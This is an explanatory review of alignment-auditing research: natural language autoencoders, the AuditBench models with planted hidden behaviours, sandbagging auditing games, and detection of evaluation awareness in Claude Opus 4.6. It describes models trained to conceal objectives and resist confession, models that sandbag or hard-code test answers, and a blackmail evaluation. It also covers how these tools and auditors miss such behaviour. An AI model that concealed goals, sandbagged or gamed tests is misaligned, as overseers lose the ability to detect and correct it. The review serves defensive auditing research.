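A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in words, so nobody has to label features. It uses two language models, both made from the model under study, and works in four steps.

1. The model under study, which stays unchanged, reads a text. The researchers record its activation h at one layer and one token, and scale it to a length of 1.
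2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The prompt has h inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads z without seeing h. It produces an estimate of the activation, R(z).
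4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the *reconstruction loss*, which is the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the explanation as its input and the true activation as its target. The verbalizer writes the explanations and learns by reinforcement learning, earning more reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*,

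FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that did no better than always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.8, for instance, and the NLA's error was 0.24, the FVE would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. A more basic problem is that the verbalizer writes nonsense at first, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.

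Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both copies a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it further. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

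With the warm start, the explanations show little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Further training does not make false details rarer, though claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about specifics.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for a single layer of Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

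### An audit without the training data

Nobody knows the right answer when an NLA reads a deployed model such as Claude Opus 4.6, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Haiku model, whose planted objective is known, to test NLAs. This time some of the agents had no access to the model's training data, as Hubinger had proposed. The researchers also trained the NLA and a comparison SAE only on generic text, without the planted documents.

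The investigator agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different tools in different runs. A run succeeded if the agent established that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs without access to training data, while those without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

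In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its oddities, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and applied the NLA throughout the answer. Some of the explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The value of an NLA depended on what else the agent had:

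| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text, including the planted documents | No gain, since searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Success rose | No reliable gain |

Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the data. The agents seem to have assumed that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, and they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. Agents without that data often searched the pretraining text for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately.

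The NLA helped agents work out what the individual oddities had in common, but it did not help them find significantly more oddities. Identifying the pattern is harder and matters more for predicting what the model will do next.

The first of two reasons for caution about the 12 to 15% is the choice of layer. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such hint about which layer to use. They could train NLAs at several layers, but each one would take more compute, and they would then have to decide which to trust.

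It is also unclear whether the explanations reflect the activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the planted model, so it inherits what that model learned about the Oxford study. It might therefore mention reward models even when the activation contains nothing about them. Li and colleagues found that models used to describe activations did something similar with ordinary facts.

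The layer result is some evidence against this, because the later-layer verbalizers presumably started with the same knowledge and did not mention reward models. A more direct check would be to feed the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku writing an ordinary recipe. If it still mentioned reward models, the knowledge would be coming from the verbalizer, not the activations. The source bears on whether NLAs can read activations, and so on whether they would work on a model whose copy was less likely to reveal the flaw, though a developer who only wants to catch the flaw might not care.

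These results can't be compared directly with the 13% that Bricken and colleagues reported, so they don't show whether a year of work brought progress. The 2025 agents could search the training data, and they ran on a different model with different supporting software. The grading also changed. The old grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from the model's internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause for such evidence and adjusted the grader until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. The sound comparison is between the 2026 study's agents with and without an NLA.

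### A target that stands still

On this one model, the tools did get better. In 2025 every team that won did so by finding the planted documents, and the agents needed an SAE trained on those documents. In 2026 some agents identified the objective without the documents. That is much closer to what an auditor would need if a model's bad objective had no obvious source in its training data.

These audits don't settle whether the tools scale, because only the investigators became more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as an investigator, is far more capable than the target, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a developer auditing its newest model will seldom have a much stronger one to do the auditing. The series therefore tests only half of the growing-effort standard, under which investigators and targets improve together.

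The flaw was also unusually easy to put into words. The model's training data included explicit descriptions of its objective, and Marks and colleagues suspect that this helped many of their techniques, including SAEs and direct questioning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that some information in a model might be impossible to verbalize. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even though other tools can detect it.

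Results on other planted flaws vary widely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report catching all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, some of the five models were deliberately underperforming, and the investigators judged only one of the five correctly at first, and later two. This variation is a good reason to use benchmarks with many planted flaws, such as AuditBench.

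A fixed target also becomes less useful as a test once its answer is widely known. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator partly because it lacked knowledge of the original game, which has been public since March 2025. Later models may well have been trained on text about the chocolate and the Oxford study. People who develop tools also learn the answer, as the choice of layer shows.

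In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks argued for more research of this kind, with progress measured by a rising score. Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which no existing measure can compare with the old ones. The history of this game partly supports Ngo's objection. When a tool appeared that could find the objective in a new way, the old grader undervalued the evidence, and the researchers had to change the grader. But if they had not already known the model's objective, they would have had much less reason to think that the tool had found anything.

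To test scaling, researchers could train several generations of models on the same documents, train each model to conceal its objective, and check that each one generalises to the held-out biases. They would choose the NLA's layer by a rule fixed in advance and use investigators no more capable than the model under audit. This seems feasible because training on these documents has already worked on two quite different models.

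## A benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours

A tool that finds one planted objective might miss another, so *AuditBench* consists of 56 models with planted behaviours, which an AI agent audited with a range of tools. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and a third hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be writing synthetic data.

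### Building the models

The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on *example conversations*, 3,000 in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on *synthetic documents*, 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Only the document models were therefore trained on descriptions of their flaw, as the reward-model sycophant was.

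At first, document models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and conversation models on about 9%, according to the March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench*. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, at two strengths. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote those answers to remove the admissions. The weaker training taught models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger training, which used a method called KTO, also taught them to avoid the original confessions. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two strengths of training against confession.

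The paper's figures have changed since the first version. Some strongly trained models kept writing after their answer and invented the user's reply, because on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the text to imitate. The researchers noticed this, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The results below come from the latest version, except those from other papers.

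### The investigator and its tools

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

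Three of the black-box tools get the target to write something other than a normal answer. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the opening of the target's answer and the target continues it. With *user sampling*, the target writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also has a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and the agent sees all the results. The last black-box tool gives the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that stages worrying situations.

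The five white-box tools are SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The *logit lens* converts an activation from partway through the network into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about activations it receives as input. It resembles an NLA, but the user can choose the question. *AuditBench* put the same question to the oracle five times at every token because its answers vary.

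### What the agent found

| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each tool's figure averages 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours, so a difference of one or two points between tools means little. Scaffolded text completion's 22-point lead over chat is too large to dismiss for that reason.

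That lead depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour:

| Planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat (average of five) | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point apart | About 31%, averaged over both strengths |
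| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | (included above) |

The 31% follows from the other figures, since the four groups are equally large and average 58.0%. Text completion probably does so well on document models because they learned their behaviour from raw documents, and continuing raw text makes them produce similar ones. Most of the best black-box tool's lead thus comes from the training format, and its 58.0% is a poor predictor of its performance on a flaw that nobody had described in 40,000 documents.

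The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% on document models with weaker concealment training to 22.2% on conversation models with stronger training. In that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. White-box tools went from a small advantage to a small disadvantage within the benchmark as concealment improved, so *AuditBench* gives little support to the idea that they become more useful once a model conceals things well.

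This may be partly because the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment training. For example, they chose how strictly to filter SAE features by checking which setting gave the most useful evidence on those 12. If they had tuned the tools on strongly trained models, performance on those models might have dropped less.

### A hidden opinion about regulation

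One behaviour shows what a white-box tool can add. The model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discusses specific legislation. An agent that chats about other subjects will see nothing unusual. On the document version with weaker concealment training, the agent found the behaviour this often:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAEs | 8 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
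| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The SAE output included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. The agent used these to choose a subject, then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. The features did not reveal the model's opinion, which the agent could learn from the model's answers.

This is a success for the SAE and a larger one for the oracle. But two black-box tools did at least as well as the oracle, treating scores of 14 and 15 out of 16 as a tie. The researchers had also tuned the white-box tools on 12 models that included this one, where those tools performed best.

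No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling raised success to 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the conversation version. It worked because the model, when made to write the user's message, wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could compare how the model treated people from different companies.

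The white-box tools had little chance of revealing the favouritism, because the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools gave the agent a fixed report on 50 generic prompts and could not be applied to texts it chose. If nobody in those prompts claims to work at Anthropic, the activations may contain no sign of the favouritism. The scaffolded tools accepted hints from the agent and produced new prompts to match. An agent that could use an oracle on any conversation might have done better.

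### Evidence that goes to waste

Tools often revealed a behaviour without helping the agent identify it, which *AuditBench* calls the *tool-to-agent gap*. To measure it, the researchers also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model received all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well in these tests did not always improve the agent's results.

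One cause is that agents barely use some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs at finding the document-planted behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably reveals. With prefilling, agents often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

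Noisy output can also draw an agent away from methods that work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the agents investigated those confessions.

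The last cause is that agents struggle to get from evidence to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to this behaviour, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Agents can also misinterpret black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

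Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that a clue points to it, so a tool can look excellent in a demonstration but be of little use in an audit.

### Whose ability the benchmark measures

Every success rate in *AuditBench* depends on the tool, the target and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable investigator might use the tools better, which would increase their advantage. It might also ask better questions and need the tools less. Suppose a stronger investigator raised success with chat alone from 35% to 60%, and success with some tool from 45% to 62%. The tool's advantage would fall from 10 percentage points to 2, although the tool had not changed. Results from one investigator can't show which effect would be larger.

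Scaffolding reduces the agent's work by writing many good prompts for it. With scaffolding, three tools that had been useless became the three best. *AuditBench* suggests that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. If so, some of the tool-to-agent gap would close without any advance in interpretability.

An earlier experiment, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did vary the model behind the investigating agent. Access to the white-box tool helped the agent greatly, but switching between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no credible difference. A weaker agent gained even more from the tool. This pattern is consistent with the planting leaving traces so obvious that almost any agent could recognise them in the tool's output.

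### Later tools on the same models

Other teams have since used these models to test their own tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the benchmark's honesty-steering tool with one that uses a different steering method and new examples to define honesty. On document models, the new tool found about 83 to 91% of the planted behaviours, compared with 35 to 39% for the original. The original tool's poor result was therefore at least partly due to its implementation, and the same may be true of other white-box tools' results. However, the new figures cover only document models, where scaffolded text completion already succeeds about 85% of the time, so a result on conversation models would be more informative.

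In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known planted behaviour, and trained a single add-on to the weights that makes any of these copies describe what it has learned. The add-on also helps the investigator with *AuditBench* models, even though none were used in its training. With it, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

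Those comparison figures appear to predate the retraining. In the latest version of *AuditBench*, the best black-box tool reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than six points. The method needs access to the weights, but it does not explain any of the model's computations.

With the adapter, answers from the open-source copy of the reward-model sycophant disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. But none of the answers mentioned the objective those biases served, which was to score well with a reward model.

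A frontier model already has its flaws when a developer starts building an adapter for it. Shenoy and colleagues also tested this case by using *AuditBench* models as the starting point. For two behaviours, the share of answers that reported the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Direct questioning had revealed neither behaviour, so the adapter still helped, but much less than it did with behaviours added after the starting point.

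Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that this kind of add-on can memorise the models in its training set instead of learning to read new ones. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models, which raised the rate of correct reports on *AuditBench* by 4.7 percentage points.

### No comparison by size yet

*AuditBench* also includes smaller models, made from Qwen 3 14B with the same methods and data. The researchers measured only how strongly these models show their behaviours and how often they confess. They did not run the investigator on them, so the results can't show how its success varies with model size. Even if they had, a difference in success between the Qwen and Llama models could be due to their different developers as easily as to their size.

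The planting may also have worked less well in the smaller model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the Qwen models against preregistered criteria, and only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. If an agent failed to find the behaviour in one of the other six, the behaviour may have been weak or absent. A fair comparison would first match the strength of each behaviour across model sizes, as Szablewski and colleagues did across training methods.

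The results closest to a trend with model size come from introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues trained one for each of three Qwen 3 models, and the share of correct self-reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. This is a more direct test of scaling than anything in *AuditBench*, because the method, the kinds of planted behaviour and the scoring stayed the same.

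The evidence is still limited. The test behaviours were new, but they came from the same categories as the training behaviours. The largest model is small by current standards. The method also relies on the model to describe itself accurately once trained to do so. These models had no reason to deceive the adapter, but a more capable model with an objective to protect might.

### Accusing innocent models

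All 56 *AuditBench* models have a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often a tool would flag a model that has nothing wrong with it. Developers need to know this, because a tool that flags every model doesn't help them decide which ones to release.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) deliberately included innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means hiding one's abilities in an evaluation, and a model that did it could pass a safety test by seeming too weak to be dangerous. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models.

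In the first phase, the investigators read transcripts, tried many prompts and used linear probes for deception. They flagged all three innocent models and only one of the two sandbaggers, so they judged one of the five models correctly. A quarter of the models they flagged were sandbaggers, compared with an expected two in five if they had picked models at random.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers on many of the tests, where black-box methods were much less effective. But the distracting habits also caused false alarms on innocent models, and the investigators could not tell which readings to trust.

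In the second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. The investigators got two of five correct. This uncertainty may not matter to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability either way.

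The game had one team of investigators and too few models to estimate an error rate. The sandbaggers may also have been harder to detect than a model that decides to sandbag through its own reasoning, because direct training had taught them to underperform without writing out any reasoning about it.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on the two sandbaggers. The two models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, while comparable *AuditBench* models that do not sandbag reported it in 15.8%. Someone who began at even odds and saw one such answer should put the probability that the model sandbags at about 68% (33.0 / (33.0 + 15.8)). That is more evidence than earlier methods had found, which was almost none, but far too little to accuse a model of sandbagging.

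### Traces of the planting

The main objection to *AuditBench* and similar tests is that narrow training leaves traces that make planted flaws unnaturally easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reveals these traces with a simple calculation. Run the original model and the altered one on 10,000 random web texts, and at each of the first five tokens compute

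δ = average of (activation after the training − activation before it).

δ contained a lot about the subject of the training, even though the texts had nothing to do with that subject. If the training had changed only how the model handles that subject, δ should have contained little about it. In one case, the researchers had trained a model on risky financial advice. When they converted δ into related words, they got "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

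An agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The training seems to have made the models represent the subject all the time, because every training example was about it. Training on ordinary chat, which covers many subjects, left almost no such trace.

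*AuditBench* responds to the objection by varying how the behaviours are trained in, so that no conclusion depends on one method. The results justify this, because the researchers would have reported that white-box tools help if they had tested only the document models with weaker concealment training. But all four groups of models come from brief training on top of the same finished model, and the researchers concede that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged more diffusely. If so, even the 22.2% on the hardest group may be too high an estimate for such models.

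Two ways of making planted flaws more realistic have had mixed success. The first is to mix unrelated texts into the training data. In the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, adding one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. But the models sometimes also learned the planted facts less well, which could explain part of the drop.

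Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour's strength constant and found no consistent benefit from mixing. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Teaching a fresh model by imitation worked better. Szablewski and colleagues planted a behaviour in one model and trained a different model on its answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on the imitators, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models that showed it about equally often. The imitators learned from another model's ordinary-sounding answers, so they probably never picked up the odd style of the artificial training data. These models had about a billion parameters, so the drop may not be the same size in Llama 70B.

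The tools also generally did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the behaviour. An auditor of a frontier model may have no such version.

Crude planting can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that many had lost some general ability. Two models expressed a planted belief about baking at equal rates, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. The logit lens gave more relevant words for the model that answered normally. Across the 19, it tended to work better on models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A damaged model is therefore a poor stand-in for a frontier model, and a tool's failure on it may reflect the damage.

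Partly for this reason, the latest version of *AuditBench* includes a check on three of the retrained models. On average, they kept 95.4% of the original Llama's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes made up facts or went off topic.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The most direct way to answer the objection is to test tools on behaviours that arose on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, an AI agent searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

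Such experiments give a known answer without anyone planting a behaviour. The researchers showed a second agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. The agents ran on models from three leading companies, and none of the tools improved their predictions for either of the two models tested. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools, but that didn't help either. So weak investigators probably don't explain the failure.

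A difference between planted and natural behaviours may explain this. A planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as AI regulation in the activations for a generic question, so an agent can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. Nothing is out of place in the random-number case. The words "max" and "min" are in the prompt and the wrong range is in the answer, and the agent needs to know that the words caused the error. The tools usually described both the words and the range, but the NLA's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

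This is strong evidence against using success on planted flaws to predict success on natural ones, but it does not show that the tools would miss a hidden objective in a frontier model. An objective that shaped many answers might well appear as an out-of-place concept, whereas these behaviours were mostly local mistakes and quirks with a cause in the prompt. The agents could also read the whole conversation, which left less for the tools to add.

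One newer method has worked on both kinds of behaviour. Kane and colleagues train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small random share of the trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it openly. They measure

R = (how strongly the behaviour appears after the restricted training) / (how strongly it appears after unrestricted training).

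The method separated all seven of the *AuditBench* Qwen models from the original Qwen, even though the training examples were merely related to the planted behaviours. It also worked on a behaviour that had not been planted. A large automated search had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it never ran, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending hard drugs.

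The method tests behaviour after training, so its success is weak evidence about whether anyone can read a model's internals. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour beforehand to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The search for prompts may be as useful as the method itself, because it provides known answers about behaviours nobody planted, though only those that some prompt brings out.

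## Checking a reading of a deployed model when the answer is unknown

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without having planted a hidden objective in it. When a tool indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, researchers had no known answer to check that reading against. This is true of every deployed model, and whether interpretability scales matters most for those models.

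When researchers don't know the right answer, they can check a *reading* (a tool's output about a model's activations) in two ways. The reading may lead them to a fact they can confirm without the tool, such as an error in the training data. They can also change the model's situation in a way that should change its internal state, and see whether the reading changes as predicted. Either check gives little evidence that the reading is right if a wrong reading would probably have passed it too.

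### Russian answers to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they sat drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the investigation. The researchers used a tool they called an activation oracle, but it wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. It was apparently an early version of the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May.

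At the word "next", the tool described the text as Russian. At "sitting", it described the text as broken English, probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also activated at "next". A model's activations at a word depend only on the text up to that word, so the vodka and the Russian answer, which come later, can't explain these readings. When the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian.

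They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The readings mentioned the right language long before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They later found training data like this.

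This is good evidence that the readings described something real. The faulty data exist whether or not the tool works, and "translated from Russian" is an odd description of an English message unless translated prompts are involved. It is weaker evidence that anyone needed the tool to find them. An engineer who saw a model answer English prompts in Russian might have searched the training data for English prompts with Russian answers without it. The researchers also chose the five transcripts because the model had switched languages. Readings of prompts that the model answered in English would show how often the tool gives a false alarm.

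A labelling mistake allowed another check. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the area of a triangle, so Opus 4.6 had earned reward for giving that answer. During training, the model sometimes calculated that the area was 24, wrote 48, corrected itself and wrote 48 again. A reading taken from the problem statement described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The researchers also used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how SAE features influence one another and the output. It traced the answer to a "say 48" feature active in the same place. The researchers had suspected memorisation before using either tool, so this case tests the tools' accuracy but not their ability to suggest new explanations.

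Even a correct and very specific detail can be hard to interpret. In a 2024 study, Claude was given fictional instructions from a company called Jones Foods. Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6 a question about animal welfare, formatted as in that study but without the instructions. The model's answer mentioned nothing from the study, but the readings included the name Jones Foods and a reference to December 2024, the month the study appeared. The tool is very unlikely to have guessed these details by chance, but it started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might have picked up a much vaguer hint and supplied the name from its own knowledge.

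When no outside fact is available to check a reading, researchers can compare tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, but the model reported that it had returned 491. Active SAE features for deception suggested a deliberate lie, but the attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and copied that answer. The deception features became active only after the model had written the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same order in the NLA's readings and concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. Agreement between tools is weaker support than finding a faulty training file, because the tools all use the same model's activations and could share a mistake.

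### Does the model suspect a test?

There is no record of whether a model suspects that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on changing the conditions. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description indicated awareness of an evaluation, and they counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions and agreed with the language model on 97%. A separate grader checked whether Opus 4.6 had voiced any suspicion in its text.

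The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the method flagged 2, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. They also included real traffic that filters had marked as harmful, because it resembles safety tests, and the method's flag rate was low there too. They then applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The flag rate was above 5% on 10 of them, and on 7 of those 10 the model's outputs never expressed suspicion. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the flag rate was 26%.

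Next, they steered the model with the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, one of which stated that it was being tested. Adding this direction raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Two of the six were knowledge tests on which the model's outputs had expressed no suspicion of being tested.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

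The steering result is probably the least informative. The researchers added a "being tested" pattern at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result shows that the NLA can recognise the pattern but not that the model forms it unprompted.

The comparison with real use has a different problem, because evaluations also differ from ordinary requests in subject and format. Some descriptions counted as awareness only because they named a benchmark, such as by calling a problem "GPQA-style". A model might detect that a problem resembles a benchmark without treating the situation as a test.

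Rewriting the prompts is a better check, since the task stays the same. But a tool that detected only exam formatting would also pass this check. Tests without any exam formatting, and real users' requests that look like exam questions, would help show whether the tool detects the format or the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

### Direction without calibration

The 26% on SWE-bench does not mean that the model was 26% sure of being tested, or even that it suspected a test on 26% of the problems. The figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each token independently has a probability p of producing a description that counts, the share of transcripts flagged after n tokens is

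1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 50 tokens, a rate of 26% corresponds to p of about 0.6%. The same p would give a rate of 3% with 5 tokens and 95% with 500. Real tokens are not independent, but the example shows how arbitrary the level of the rate is. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because, for any fixed n, the rate rises when such descriptions become more frequent. This is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings move in the right direction.

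The 4% floor is also uncertain, because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary coding work. The lower rate on claude.ai makes this less worrying.

On the blackmail test, the NLA unexpectedly flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the number in which the model stated it outright. In this test, the model is told that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It was the only evaluation on which more than 5% of transcripts contained stated suspicion. Sampling is part of the reason for the NLA's lower count. The responses ran to several thousand tokens, and the suspicion took up a small part of them. If it took up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens would miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), even with a perfect NLA.

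Sampling does not fully explain the misses, because readings from tokens right next to where the model voiced its suspicion did not mention it either. This is the closest the study comes to having a known answer, since the model had plainly considered whether it was in a test. The information may have been in another layer or at other tokens, but readings that don't mention suspicion are still poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

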